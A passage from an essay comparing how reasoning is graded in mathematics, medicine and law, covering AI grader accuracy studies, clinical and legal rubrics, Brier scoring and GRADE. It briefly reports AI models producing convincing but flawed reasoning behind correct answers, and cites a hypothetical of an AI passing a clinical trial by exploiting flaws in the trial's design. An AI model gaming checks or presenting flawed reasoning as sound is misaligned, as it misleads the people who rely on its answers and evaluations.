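| Proof in prose | Its content is true, fits the problem and the earlier steps, and doesn't rest on an earlier error | Experts' marks |
| Clinical reasoning | It is clinically appropriate, the case supports it, and it omits no important qualification | Doctors' marks |
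| Human rights judgment | It applies the required legal test to the facts as fully as the court did | The court's own reasoning |

### Proofs in prose

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in prose and leave out steps they expect readers to fill in, so grading a proof takes judgement. After four years, the twelve referees of the proof of the Kepler conjecture were still not certain it was correct.

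AI models have made proofs harder to mark. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, warned in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI-written proofs can look flawless and still contain errors that are hard to spot but foolish once found. A weak student's false proof tends to look clumsy, which alerts the marker. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts mark AI models' solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. When two AI models marked the same solutions, the scores were up to 20 times as high, because the models gave credit for unjustified steps.

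Those models are now out of date, but newer ones still make many mistakes. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight newer models graded the individual steps of 100 solutions to Olympiad problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 97 per cent of the correct steps but also 54 per cent of the faulty ones. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 14 per cent of the faulty steps but rejected 44 per cent of the correct ones. None of the eight was its developer's strongest model, so the best available graders may do better.

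A proof checker makes neither kind of mistake unless it has a bug. A proof of the same theorem can therefore get a near-certain grade in Lean and a doubtful one in prose, so the certainty of a grade depends on whether the argument is in formal or ordinary language as well as on its subject. Mathematicians who disagree about a prose proof can ask its author to add detail until a proof checker can verify it. A doctor or a lawyer who filled in every detail would still have an argument that new information could overturn.

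### "Clinically defensible" inferences

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, September 2026, revised October) sets out a scheme for marking AI models' written answers about patients. It covers seven areas, including factual accuracy, reasoning, uncertainty and safety, and uses marks from 1 to 5. Markers judge whether each inference is "clinically defensible given the evidence available at that point". Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo chose not to require strict *entailment*, the link that makes an argument logically valid.

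For this part of the rubric, three of the five levels are roughly as follows:

- **1:** a fundamental error or contradiction undermines the conclusion or could lead to harm.
- **3:** the reasoning is mostly defensible, with one or two questionable inferences that don't change the main conclusion.
- **5:** every inference is well supported, and the answer explains how the evidence supports it.

By this standard, the argument for giving encainide to heart-attack survivors might have earned a 4 in 1987, and the trial's results would not lower the mark, because graders may not use hindsight. This seems right for medicine, but the standard doesn't transfer to mathematics. A proof with one or two questionable inferences would get a 3 under the clinical rubric, but a mathematician would say it had not yet proved anything.

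Mathematics and medicine also count errors differently. Under the instructions that Kohli and colleagues used for mathematics, any step that relies on an earlier error is also wrong. For clinical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues tell graders to record each underlying error once, and to lower other marks only if the error affects them separately. Suppose an argument has a false second step and eight good inferences that depend on it. It has nine faulty steps under the mathematical rule but one recorded error under the clinical rule.

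Nobody has validated the rubric. Jiang and colleagues say they have not tested whether graders agree, whether the marks measure clinical reasoning, or whether using it helps anyone. They also note that trained examiners using a version of an older tool for assessing medical trainees reached only fair to good agreement. They warn against assuming that scores from different types of task are comparable, even within medicine. Someone must also write a key for each case before grading starts, listing the findings and actions that matter, so a score of 4 depends partly on who wrote the key.

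### Different rules within medicine

Medicine doesn't have a single rule for a good inference. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, wrote clinical problems of four kinds, and Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, turned the rule for each into instructions for AI models:

| Question | Rule | Example of a mistake |
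|---|---|---|
| Did the treatment work? | Compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. | Concluding that a drug works because its side effects were mild |
| Is this treatment suitable? | Check drug, dose, schedule and diagnosis together. | Approving the right drug at nearly five times the standard dose |
| Which report should we believe? | Give measurements more weight than opinions. | Accepting a doctor's diagnosis of a heart attack without any heart tests |
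| Which risk matters most? | Combine how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. | Not ordering an urgent scan when a patient may become paralysed |

On problems about combinations of drug, dose and diagnosis, the model DeepSeek R1 got 48 per cent right when it had to work out which rule applied, and 90 per cent right when the researchers told it which one did. A human grader also has to recognise what kind of inference a step is before marking it. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

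The earlier study also shows how easily a field's own standards can enter a test meant to be purely logical. The task in each problem is to decide whether a statement follows from a report, contradicts it, or neither. The study defines a contradiction as two statements that cannot both be true. In one type of problem, the report gives measurements from patients who took a drug, with no comparison group, and the statement is that the drug was effective. The answer key lists this as a "contradiction". But a drug can be effective even if nobody compared it with anything, so by the study's definition the answer should be "neither". The key follows a sensible medical convention of rejecting claims of effectiveness that lack a comparison.

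On average, the six models in that study correctly answered 92 per cent of questions about the relevant medical knowledge but only 25 per cent of the inference problems. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models knew the facts but couldn't use them. That may be largely true, but a strictly logical answer to a question about effectiveness would have been marked wrong.

### What doctors' marks look like at scale

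Zheng and colleagues built the largest of these clinical collections. They took questions from seven existing medical datasets, each with a correct line of reasoning, and used AI models to insert 14 types of error, such as a missing safety check or two events in reverse order. After 86 physicians at leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the results, 6,500 questions remained for testing, with about 114,000 marked steps.

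Two physicians independently marked a sample of 5,763 steps and agreed on 85 per cent of them. Their *kappa* was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Doctors can therefore mark clinical steps fairly consistently, at least when someone has planted the errors. Errors that arise naturally may be vaguer and harder to agree on.

The final labels depend partly on AI models, because the researchers adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it. They dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions because the correction lacked that support. Some of those corrections may have been mistakes, but the rule also removed cases where only a doctor saw a problem. These could be the cases where it is hardest to say what is defensible.

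The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, scored 75 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faulty and correct steps. The researchers' own grader scored 87, but it had trained on errors made by the same process as those in the test. Other models differed widely in strictness. QwQ-32B caught 86 per cent of the faulty steps but accepted only 16 per cent of the correct ones, while Meditron3-8B caught 10 per cent and accepted 96 per cent. A mark of "correct" therefore means something different from each of these two models, even though both graded the same medical texts.

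### The same graders in mathematics and medicine

Kohli and colleagues tested their eight AI graders on medical reasoning as well as mathematics. The medical reasoning came from a small AI model, which had recommended what to do next in 40 real children's urology cases and explained why. Two doctors, one with more than 25 years' experience, had marked the 305 steps in its reasoning. All eight graders caught a smaller share of the faulty steps in medicine than in mathematics.

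We can express what a mark of "correct" is worth as a likelihood ratio, dividing the chance that a grader accepts a correct step by the chance that it accepts a faulty one. The table converts five graders' results into decibans:

| Grader | Faulty steps caught, mathematics | Faulty steps caught, medicine | Weight of "correct", mathematics | Weight of "correct", medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86% | 43% | 6.0 | 1.6 |
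| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 70% | 28% | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 21% | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 41% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31% | 4% | 1.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-OSS-120B's approval of a medical step provides less than one deciban of evidence that the step is good, which is barely noticeable. Qwen3-30B's approval provides none, because it accepted good and bad steps at the same rate, 96 per cent.

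Part of the difference may come from the definition of a faulty step. The doctors called 74 of the steps incorrect and another 71 uncertain, a category that included vague, hedged or only partly true steps. The researchers counted both groups as faulty, but their instructions to the AI graders didn't mention vague or partly true steps, so the graders may have accepted some of them.

The definition could explain all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decline. If the model accepted every uncertain step, then all of its 59 or so rejections of faulty steps were of plainly incorrect ones, and it caught 80 per cent of those, far more than in mathematics. The definition can't explain all of GPT-OSS-120B's decline, because that model rejected only about 30 faulty steps. Even if all 30 were plainly incorrect, it caught only 41 per cent of such steps, compared with 53 per cent of the faulty steps in mathematics.

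### A test of whether each step has support

Kohli and colleagues also tried a method that applies one rule in both fields. A model takes one or two earlier steps at a time and classifies them as establishing a later step, weakly supporting it, leaving it open or contradicting it. A separate program then works backwards from each step and accepts it if it finds a set of supporting steps that can all be traced back to the facts of the case.

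In one case, a boy's groin pain had faded, and a scan had found an enlarged vein. The model's reasoning ended by recommending no further imaging. The program rejected this because the steps supporting it were not adequately supported themselves. The doctors rejected it too, saying the boy needed a yearly ultrasound. But the program also rejected an earlier step that the doctors had accepted, which was that the lack of fever and other warning signs made an emergency unlikely.

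The method checks only whether the steps support one another, so it can't detect a false premise, and Kelvin's argument would probably get a high grade. In this it resembles a proof checker, but it is looser because it allows "weakly supports" as a link between steps.

The method's results were more even than the direct marks but not very good. The researchers' overall score combines the share of correct steps accepted with the share of faulty steps caught, and tossing a coin would score 0.5. The method scored 0.60 to 0.68 in mathematics and 0.55 to 0.58 in medicine. When GPT-OSS-120B did the labelling, a "correct" label gave 4.0 decibans of evidence in mathematics and 1.7 in medicine. Both figures are higher than those from the model's direct marking, but the gap between the fields is the same, about 2.3 decibans.

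The method also detected a different mix of errors in mathematics and medicine. In mathematics, steps with no support were about as common as steps whose support failed further back in the argument. In medicine, unsupported steps were four to seven times as common as the other kind. The AI-written clinical arguments often introduced a plausible claim without connecting it to anything, though a doctor may be able to supply the connection from general knowledge.

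### Graders trained in one field

A grader trained in one field can also be less accurate in another. Zheng and colleagues tested several mathematics-trained graders on their medical questions, and the best caught 32 per cent of the faulty steps. Their own medically trained grader caught 76 per cent of the faulty steps in medicine, but 53 per cent in one collection of mathematical solutions and 25 per cent in another. It accepted at least 95 per cent of the correct steps in all three sets.

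They describe this as an asymmetry, because the medical grader competed well with graders trained on mathematics. But its results differed more between the two mathematical collections than between medicine and the first mathematical collection. The type of error seems to matter at least as much as the subject, so a grader's error rate in "mathematics" may not be a single number either.

Freja and colleagues tested an automatic signal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word as it writes, and they measured how much these probabilities shifted from one step to the next. The shifts helped to separate solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones in mathematics, but hardly at all in medicine. The researchers used only small models, and the medical questions were multiple-choice, so some right answers may have been lucky guesses after poor reasoning. Still,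 the results give little reason to trust a pass mark in medicine if it was set using mathematics.

### Legal claims that can be looked up

Almost anyone can check some of the claims in a lawyer's argument. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca* after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. To discover this, the other side only had to look for the cases. Checking whether a real case says what a lawyer claims takes longer, but it still mostly involves reading.

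Graders agree well on questions about statutes that have an official answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested answers to such questions. Two of the researchers marked a model's answers with the official answer and the relevant documents in front of them, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88. They say the marking didn't require specialist legal knowledge. An AI grader gave the same verdict as people in 88 per cent of cases. In nearly all its mistakes, it rejected an answer that people had accepted, for instance because the answer was correct but not specific enough.

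Two lawyers can agree that a case exists and on what it says, yet disagree about whether it *governs* a dispute. Suppose a court has ruled that a bicycle is a vehicle under a rule banning vehicles from a park, and someone is now riding an electric scooter there. One lawyer will argue that the ruling governs because scooters also endanger pedestrians, and the other that it doesn't because a scooter is closer to a toy. The grader can't look up the answer in any document and has to judge the arguments.

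### Marking legal arguments

Graders usually agree less about arguments. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three people with legal training judged whether each extract from an AI system's technical documentation complied with the European Union's AI Act. Even after a training session, their agreement was only moderate, a level the paper calls "too low for drawing strong conclusions".

*BenGER* (2026) found better agreement on solutions to German legal cases. Three reviewers marked 15 answers written by AI models. The intraclass correlation was 0.69 for a single reviewer, compared with 0.37 for a single Melbourne rater of intelligence reports, and 0.87 for the average of all three reviewers. The sample is small, and German students learn a set method for solving cases, which may help reviewers agree.

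An AI grader's marks for these answers differed from the reviewers' average by about 13 points out of 100, and the grader failed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human reviewer. The researchers also compared several AI graders and found that some were stricter than others, but all ranked the AI systems in much the same order. That agreement is enough for choosing the best system but not for a common scale, because with a pass mark of 50 the same answer could pass with one grader and fail with another.

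Using several AI graders together can help. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law, uses three graders from different companies. It cites a study of German examination scripts in which the pooled marks of three models were closer to the experts' marks than those of the best single model. But if all three graders are too lenient, averaging their marks won't correct the error.

Graders in these studies often mark an argument by comparing it with somebody else's. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) asked seven Korean lawyers whether a model's answer had covered each issue in a case and correctly predicted the conclusion on it, but did not ask them to judge the overall quality of the reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three senior law students mark GPT-5.4's reasoning about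 freedom of expression against the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A good answer had to go through four steps, and the students marked each step out of 5 for how fully it covered what the court had said.

The students gave the model an average mark of 3.95 when it had minimal instructions and 4.45 when an expert had described the four steps to it. The paragraphs of the case that it cited overlapped with the court's to the same extent in both versions, so the students' marks measured something that checking the references would have missed. Three AI graders also preferred the version with the expert's instructions and were consistent with one another, but their marks for individual answers matched the students' only weakly. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI graders can't replace human graders.

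Marking against a court's judgment gives graders a shared standard, but an answer then loses marks for leaving out something the court thought important, even when the court was wrong. A grader who used the first appeal judgment in the Clark case as the standard would have rewarded an argument that the statistical error was minor.

### Does a hard case have one right answer?

A mathematician can't accept proofs of both a statement and its negation. Whether a law examiner can give full marks to two opposite conclusions depends partly on what the law is, which has long been disputed.

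H. L. A. Hart thought that when the wording of a rule doesn't settle a case, the law has no answer and the judge has discretion to make new law. A rule against vehicles in a park, for example, may not settle whether bicycles are allowed. Ronald Dworkin disagreed. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit because nobody should profit from their own wrong.

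Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law and that the judges had not invented it. In his view, judges in hard cases should look for the principles that best fit past decisions and best justify them morally, and the right answer is the one that follows from those principles. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who could find that answer.

Skilled lawyers still disagree about hard cases after hearing every argument, but Dworkin replied that a claim can be true even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. His reply is fair, but John Finnis raised a more difficult objection, that fit with past decisions and moral justification are different measures with no common unit. Finnis compared the search for the best overall answer to a search for the novel that is both the shortest and the most romantic. If one answer fits better and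 the other is morally better, there may be no way to say which is better overall. Adding a mark for sources to a mark for logic raises the same problem. In a reply published after his death, Hart accepted that principles can be part of the law but still thought that judges would sometimes have to choose between them.

If Hart is right, opposite arguments in a hard case can both deserve the highest mark, and no fact about the law could show that either conclusion is wrong. Dworkin holds that at least one must be wrong, but nobody has Hercules' answers to check them against. Examiners therefore face much the same task on either view. For example, the AI graders in *GPBam* may credit an answer that departs from the model solution only if the departure is legally sound, and they have to judge that for themselves.

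Surveys can't settle the dispute between Hart and Dworkin. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), human annotators disagreed about many questions, and AI models chose "hard to say" more often where the annotators were divided. This could be because some questions have no right answer, as Hart thought, or because some right answers are hard to find, as Dworkin thought.

Doctors can also defend opposite recommendations for the same patient, and under the clinical rubric both could get a 5. But a trial like the one of encainide and flecainide may later show which treatment saves more lives. A later court decision is somewhat different, because on Hart's view it may create the answer that earlier lawyers were arguing about.

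### Three tests of comparability

Researchers could test whether legal and medical marks are comparable by giving lawyers and doctors the same *anchor arguments* to grade. These would have to be arguments that both groups can understand, such as those about the statistics in the Clark case. If lawyers gave them an average of 3 and doctors gave them 4, the difference would suggest how to adjust the marks. None of the studies above did this. The clinical rubric has "anchors", but these are descriptions of each level, and "defensible" may mean something stricter to a lawyer than to a doctor. However, arguments that both groups can understand may not be typical of either field.

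The same graders could also mark arguments from several fields. AI models have done this in mathematics and medicine, with poor results. The human graders in the studies above marked work in or close to their own subjects. No study here had the same graders, human or AI, mark mathematical, medical and legal reasoning under one scheme.

The strictest test is whether equal marks have equal error rates. Kohli and colleagues come closest to it, with two possible marks and two fields, and their graders fail. But even a grader that was equally skilled in both fields could fail this test. Imagine one that accepts 95 per cent of correct steps and catches 80 per cent of faulty ones everywhere:

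| | Correct steps in the field | Accepted steps that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Field A | 90% | 2% |
| Field B | 50% | 17% |

The difference arises for the same reason that a positive medical test means more in a clinic where the disease is common. For "correct" to be equally trustworthy in both fields, the grader would have to be stricter in Field B, or the scale would have to account for how common faulty steps are. In the urology cases, 52 per cent of all steps were correct. Among the steps that GPT-OSS-120B marked correct, the share was only about 57 per cent.

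With a scale from 1 to 5, researchers would need an error rate for every mark in every field. Testing 200 arguments per mark in each of mathematics, medicine and law would require 3,000 arguments, and each error rate could still be off by up to about 7 percentage points. Researchers would also need to check each argument without relying on the graders. Mathematicians could formalise some of the proofs, and doctors could use the results of trials. For law, they could use questions with official answers, but that would leave out arguments about which precedent applies.

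## Whether well-graded reasoning reaches true conclusions

Researchers would have to check thousands of conclusions to find an error rate for every mark. Anyone who can do that could skip the marks and score the conclusions directly. A forecast comes true or it doesn't, whether a lawyer, a doctor or an astrologer made it, so perhaps results are the only thing researchers can score on one scale across all fields.

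The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave some support to this view in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He scored the forecasts of 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were less accurate than those made by simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

### The Brier score

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known way of scoring forecasts in 1950. A forecaster gives a probability p that something will happen. Let o be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. In its simplest form, the *Brier score* for one question is

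(p − o)².

The overall score is the average over all the questions, so lower is better. Someone who is always certain and right scores 0, someone who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Here are two imaginary forecasters:

| Question | Did it happen? | Anna's forecast | Anna's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the appeal court quash a conviction? | No | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
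| Will a new drug reduce deaths in its trial? | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Will a bill become law by June? | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Will a proof survive refereeing? | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Will the river flood this winter? | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.084 | | 0.166 |

Ben did better on four of the five questions, but Anna has the better average because Ben was nearly sure a drug would succeed, and it failed. Because the errors are squared, one confident mistake worsens the average more than several cautious forecasts do.

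Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. Suppose Anna believes that the probability is q but reports p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Anna's report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. If we didn't square the errors, the rule would be improper. With a belief of 0.7, Anna would expect a penalty of 0.42 if she reported 0.7 and 0.30 if she claimed to be certain. Under Brier's rule, she expects 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

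The term q(1 − q) also makes it hard to compare forecasters in different fields. A forecaster who knows the exact probabilities will average a score of 0.21 on events that are 70 per cent likely, but only about 0.01 on events that are 99 per cent likely. A surgeon who predicts which patients will survive a routine operation can therefore have a much better score than a lawyer who predicts close appeals, without being a better forecaster. For a fair comparison, they would have to answer the same questions, or equally difficult ones.

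We could instead check someone's *calibration*, meaning whether about 70 per cent of the events they called 70 per cent likely happened. This works in any field, but people can do well on it without knowing much. If 70 per cent of patients recover from an illness, a doctor who says "70 per cent" to every patient is perfectly calibrated, even if the doctor can't tell which patients are more likely to recover.

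### Tasks that a program can check

AI developers use results to train models on a huge scale. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each answer, for instance by running the model's code or comparing a number with an answer key. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed, without anyone having to grade the steps.

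The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks this helps to explain why models have improved unevenly. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his view that progress has been greatest in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. Writing and consulting have no such check, and gains there have been smaller. Those gains are also harder to measure, so part of the difference may be that researchers miss some of them.

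According to The Decoder, there were rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would extend this kind of training to every field, but nothing concrete had emerged when the article appeared. Such a verifier would be close to a common scale. Its absence doesn't show that one is impossible, but AI companies have a strong commercial reason to build one.

### Luck, delay and questions that never resolve

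A single outcome is weak evidence of how well someone reasoned. If the drug in the table had worked, Ben would have beaten Anna easily, even though neither would have reasoned differently.

It may take a great many questions to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. Suppose each event in a series has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70 per cent while another says 80. In the long run the second forecaster's Brier score will be worse by 0.01, the square of the 0.1 error. Both would have to answer about 340 unrelated questions before that difference was twice as large as the typical chance variation. Even if the second forecaster said 90 per cent, they would need about 84 questions, and few judges or historians publish that many forecasts.

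Results can also come too late, and until they arrive, a grader can assess only the reasoning. People argued about Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age for decades before radioactive dating settled the question, and a patient who has to choose a treatment this week can't wait for a trial.

Many questions in law and history never get a definite answer. We can check a forecast that a court will call a bicycle a vehicle against the ruling, but the ruling doesn't settle whether the court should have called it one. A historian who argues that railway timetables helped to cause the First World War can't rerun the summer of 1914 without them. If we graded reasoning only by whether its conclusions turned out to be true, we couldn't grade most of the reasoning in these fields.

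### Right answers from faulty reasoning

An answer can also be right although the reasoning behind it is faulty, like the correct diagnosis that cited an invented blood test.

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), Qiao Jin and colleagues measured how often an OpenAI model gave flawed explanations for correct answers. They gave it 207 picture questions from a quiz for doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right answer 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for doctors. But its explanations were flawed in 35.5 per cent of the cases it got right, most often because it had misread the picture. It gave both a correct answer and a sound explanation about 53 per cent of the time.

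That model is long out of date, but newer ones have had a related problem. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues found that leading models often chose the right answer to medical questions even after the image was removed, and that the models sometimes made up convincing but flawed reasoning.

Testing a model's answers will expose bad reasoning only if the test includes enough cases where that reasoning gives wrong answers. A model might guess a diagnosis from the patient's age instead of using the scan. If age happens to predict the diagnosis throughout the test, the model will get a good score and the problem will appear only in a hospital. Reading the model's explanations could reveal the problem sooner, provided that they describe how it reached its answers.

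### Hullman on answers that nobody understands

In a 2026 talk, Terence Tao asked how comfortable people would be with a cancer treatment that an AI had produced. The hypothetical treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but nobody understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would obviously take it.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman thinks this reply misses what worries people. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026), she argues that defenders of human understanding lose the debate when they describe understanding as a pleasant mental state, because that sounds like a luxury next to a cure. She is more interested in what happens when something goes wrong. In Tao's example, the AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in the trial's design. Similarly, if a paper's claims fail and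 its authors can't explain them, other scientists have nobody to ask.

She calls the missing quality *accountability*, meaning that someone can say what a claim rests on and respond to challenges. This is a good reason to keep asking for explanations, but it doesn't show that we need an explanation before we can rely on a result. The researchers who tested encainide and flecainide couldn't explain the extra deaths, and they were still right to stop the drugs at once. An explanation matters more when we want to apply a result to cases that weren't tested, such as children or patients who take other medicines.

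### Choosing the better-justified answer

If grades for reasoning predict which conclusions are true, they are useful whenever results are late or missing. The Melbourne group that studied the intelligence rubric tested this with problems whose answers they already knew. They put 233 volunteers into 18 teams of 5 to 21 people and gave them 48 hours to solve a set of problems, such as logic puzzles, reading comprehension and working out where someone had taken a photograph. The teams had to justify their answers in writing, and they produced 279 justifications averaging 162 words.

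In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) showed raters two teams' justifications for their answers to the same problem and asked which team had justified its answer better. Raters had to pick one (a *forced choice*), and the researchers didn't tell them which answer was more accurate. One group of raters was 218 people with no training in judging arguments, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks. The other was six experts with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning who had marked students' work in logic.

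When one answer was more accurate than the other, the novices chose the more accurate answer's justification 62 per cent of the time and the experts 74 per cent. Part of the gap arose because the experts saw only nine of the 17 problems. On those nine, the figures were 66 per cent for the novices and 76 per cent for the experts, by a slightly different calculation. The experts also agreed with one another more often, on 81 per cent of pairs compared with 71 per cent for the novices. Choosing at random would produce 50 per cent agreement.

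*Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the research, counted the choice that most raters made for each pair. On that measure the novices scored 68 per cent and the experts 78, so pooling judgements helped a little.

These results show that judgements of reasoning can correlate with the truth, but a single judgement is weak evidence. If two answers are equally likely at first to be the more accurate, an expert's preference makes the odds about 2.9 to 1 in favour of the preferred answer, a shift of 4.6 decibans. A novice's preference shifts the odds by about 2.2 decibans.

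The averages also hide large differences between problems:

| Problem | Teams' answers that were correct | Novices chose the more accurate answer | Experts chose the more accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a visual pattern | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Criticising an argument | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Identifying an object | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Reading comprehension | 75% | 69% | 87% |
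| Drawing conclusions from data | 74% | 74% | 86% |
| Locating a photograph | 62% | 60% | 65% |
| Logical reasoning | 61% | 60% | 72% |
| Updating a probability | 7% | 52% | 44% |

The experts' grades for reasoning predicted the truth best on problems that most teams had solved and worst on the one that almost every team got wrong.

In the probability problem, a game-show contestant has to guess whether a person comes from group A or group B, each with 100 members. Twenty per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B have a flying licence. The person says that they have no licence. There are 80 people without a licence in group A and 40 in group B, so the probability of group A is 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent. One team explained this in a few lines. Another wrote out Bayes' theorem in symbols but used it as if the person had a licence, and got 25 per cent. A reader in a hurry could easily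 think that the second answer was better justified.

### What a choice made in seconds measures

Novices took a median of about 9 seconds per choice and experts about 14, which is too little time to read two 162-word passages and check their logic. Raters saw many pairs about the same problem, so they had usually read both passages already. The average times were longer, at 30 seconds for novices and 27 for experts, because they include the first reading. The quick choices were therefore mostly comparisons between two impressions the rater had already formed.

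Some of those impressions may have been based on the answer rather than the argument. A rater who has solved the puzzle can choose whichever team got the same result, without comparing the justifications. This would explain why raters did so well on the visual pattern. If so, the study measured the raters' ability to solve problems as well as their ability to judge reasoning. Researchers could separate the two abilities by hiding the final answers.

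*Belief bias* is a related worry. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, even when the argument is invalid. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) reports two experiments in which participants saw two short arguments side by side and had to say which was valid. The bias did not appear, but beliefs affected the results when participants could see only one set of premises at a time. The Melbourne raters had both texts on the screen, but they had to read one and then the other because the texts were much longer than syllogisms.

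Length is another possible cue, since longer justifications tended to support more accurate answers, with a correlation of 0.27. The share of comparisons that a justification won correlated with accuracy at 0.34 when novices judged and 0.41 when experts did. Raters' judgments therefore predicted accuracy better than length did, but only slightly better for novices.

Marcoci and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from 121 measures of wording. On new texts about the same problems, its predictions correlated at above 0.5 with raters' choices. The version trained on novices' choices needed only two of the measures. One counts words for comparisons and past cases, such as "than", "average" and "last", and the other measures signs that a writer is adding detail, such as "in addition".

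Words like these may accompany good reasoning, since a careful writer compares things and adds detail. But when the researchers tested the models on new problems, their scores generally did not predict accuracy as well as a simple word count did. Features that marked a good answer to one kind of problem were less reliable signs of a good answer to another kind. All these problems were puzzles with known solutions, and they differ from one another far less than arguments in law and medicine do.

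### GRADE's four levels

The most widely used system for grading evidence is medicine's *GRADE* (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Researchers developed it in the 2000s, after a review of 106 earlier rating systems found that none could tell strong evidence from weak. *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 110 professional organisations have endorsed GRADE.

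A GRADE rating applies to all the evidence for one estimate, such as the estimate that a drug cuts deaths by a fifth. *Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations* gives the meaning of the four levels, which are roughly:

| Level | How the true effect compares with the estimate |
|---|---|
| High | We are very confident that it is close. |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but it could be substantially different. |
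| Low | It may be substantially different. |
| Very low | It is probably substantially different. |

Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and evidence from studies that only observe patients starts at "low". Raters then take off one or two levels for each serious problem:

- flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies;
- results that differ from study to study;
- evidence that is indirect, for instance because the patients or outcomes are not quite the ones in question;
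- too few patients for a precise estimate;
- signs that researchers published only the favourable studies.

Suppose several randomised trials show that a drug suppresses extra heartbeats, and doctors want to know whether it saves lives. The evidence's rating starts at "high" but drops at least one level because the trials did not count deaths. If the trials were also small, the rating drops to "low". Raters can move observational evidence up if the effect is very large (*Core GRADE 4*, 2025).

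GRADE still depends on judgement, since two people can disagree about whether a flaw is serious. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports moderate agreement between two trained raters who worked alone to grade the evidence for 16 outcomes. Later research by Gartlehner's group, described below, found an intraclass correlation of 0.56. This is higher than the 0.37 for a single Melbourne rater of intelligence reports, but more than two-fifths of the variation in grades still came from something other than the evidence.

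### Whether highly graded findings hold up

Nobody can look up a drug's true effect, so researchers test GRADE by checking whether estimates stay the same as new studies appear. This test fits the system's older definitions. *Non-pharmacological interventions for the improvement of post-stroke activities of daily living* uses one of them, in which evidence is "high" if further research is very unlikely to change our confidence in the estimate.

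Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, began with 50 large sets of trials from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. Cochrane's reviewers had rated the evidence from every set "high". For each set, the researchers took only the earliest trials, such as the first four or the first six, and calculated the estimate from those alone. This gave them 160 smaller bodies of evidence. Two of thirteen professional reviewers graded each one without seeing the final results.

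An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed. The researchers used three definitions of "similar", some stricter than others. In a survey, people who produce or use such reviews had said that at least 86 per cent of "high" findings should stay stable. Between 71 and 76 per cent did, depending on the definition. They expected no more than 33 per cent of "very low" findings to be stable, but at least 54 per cent were. Only the "moderate" findings matched expectations on all three definitions.

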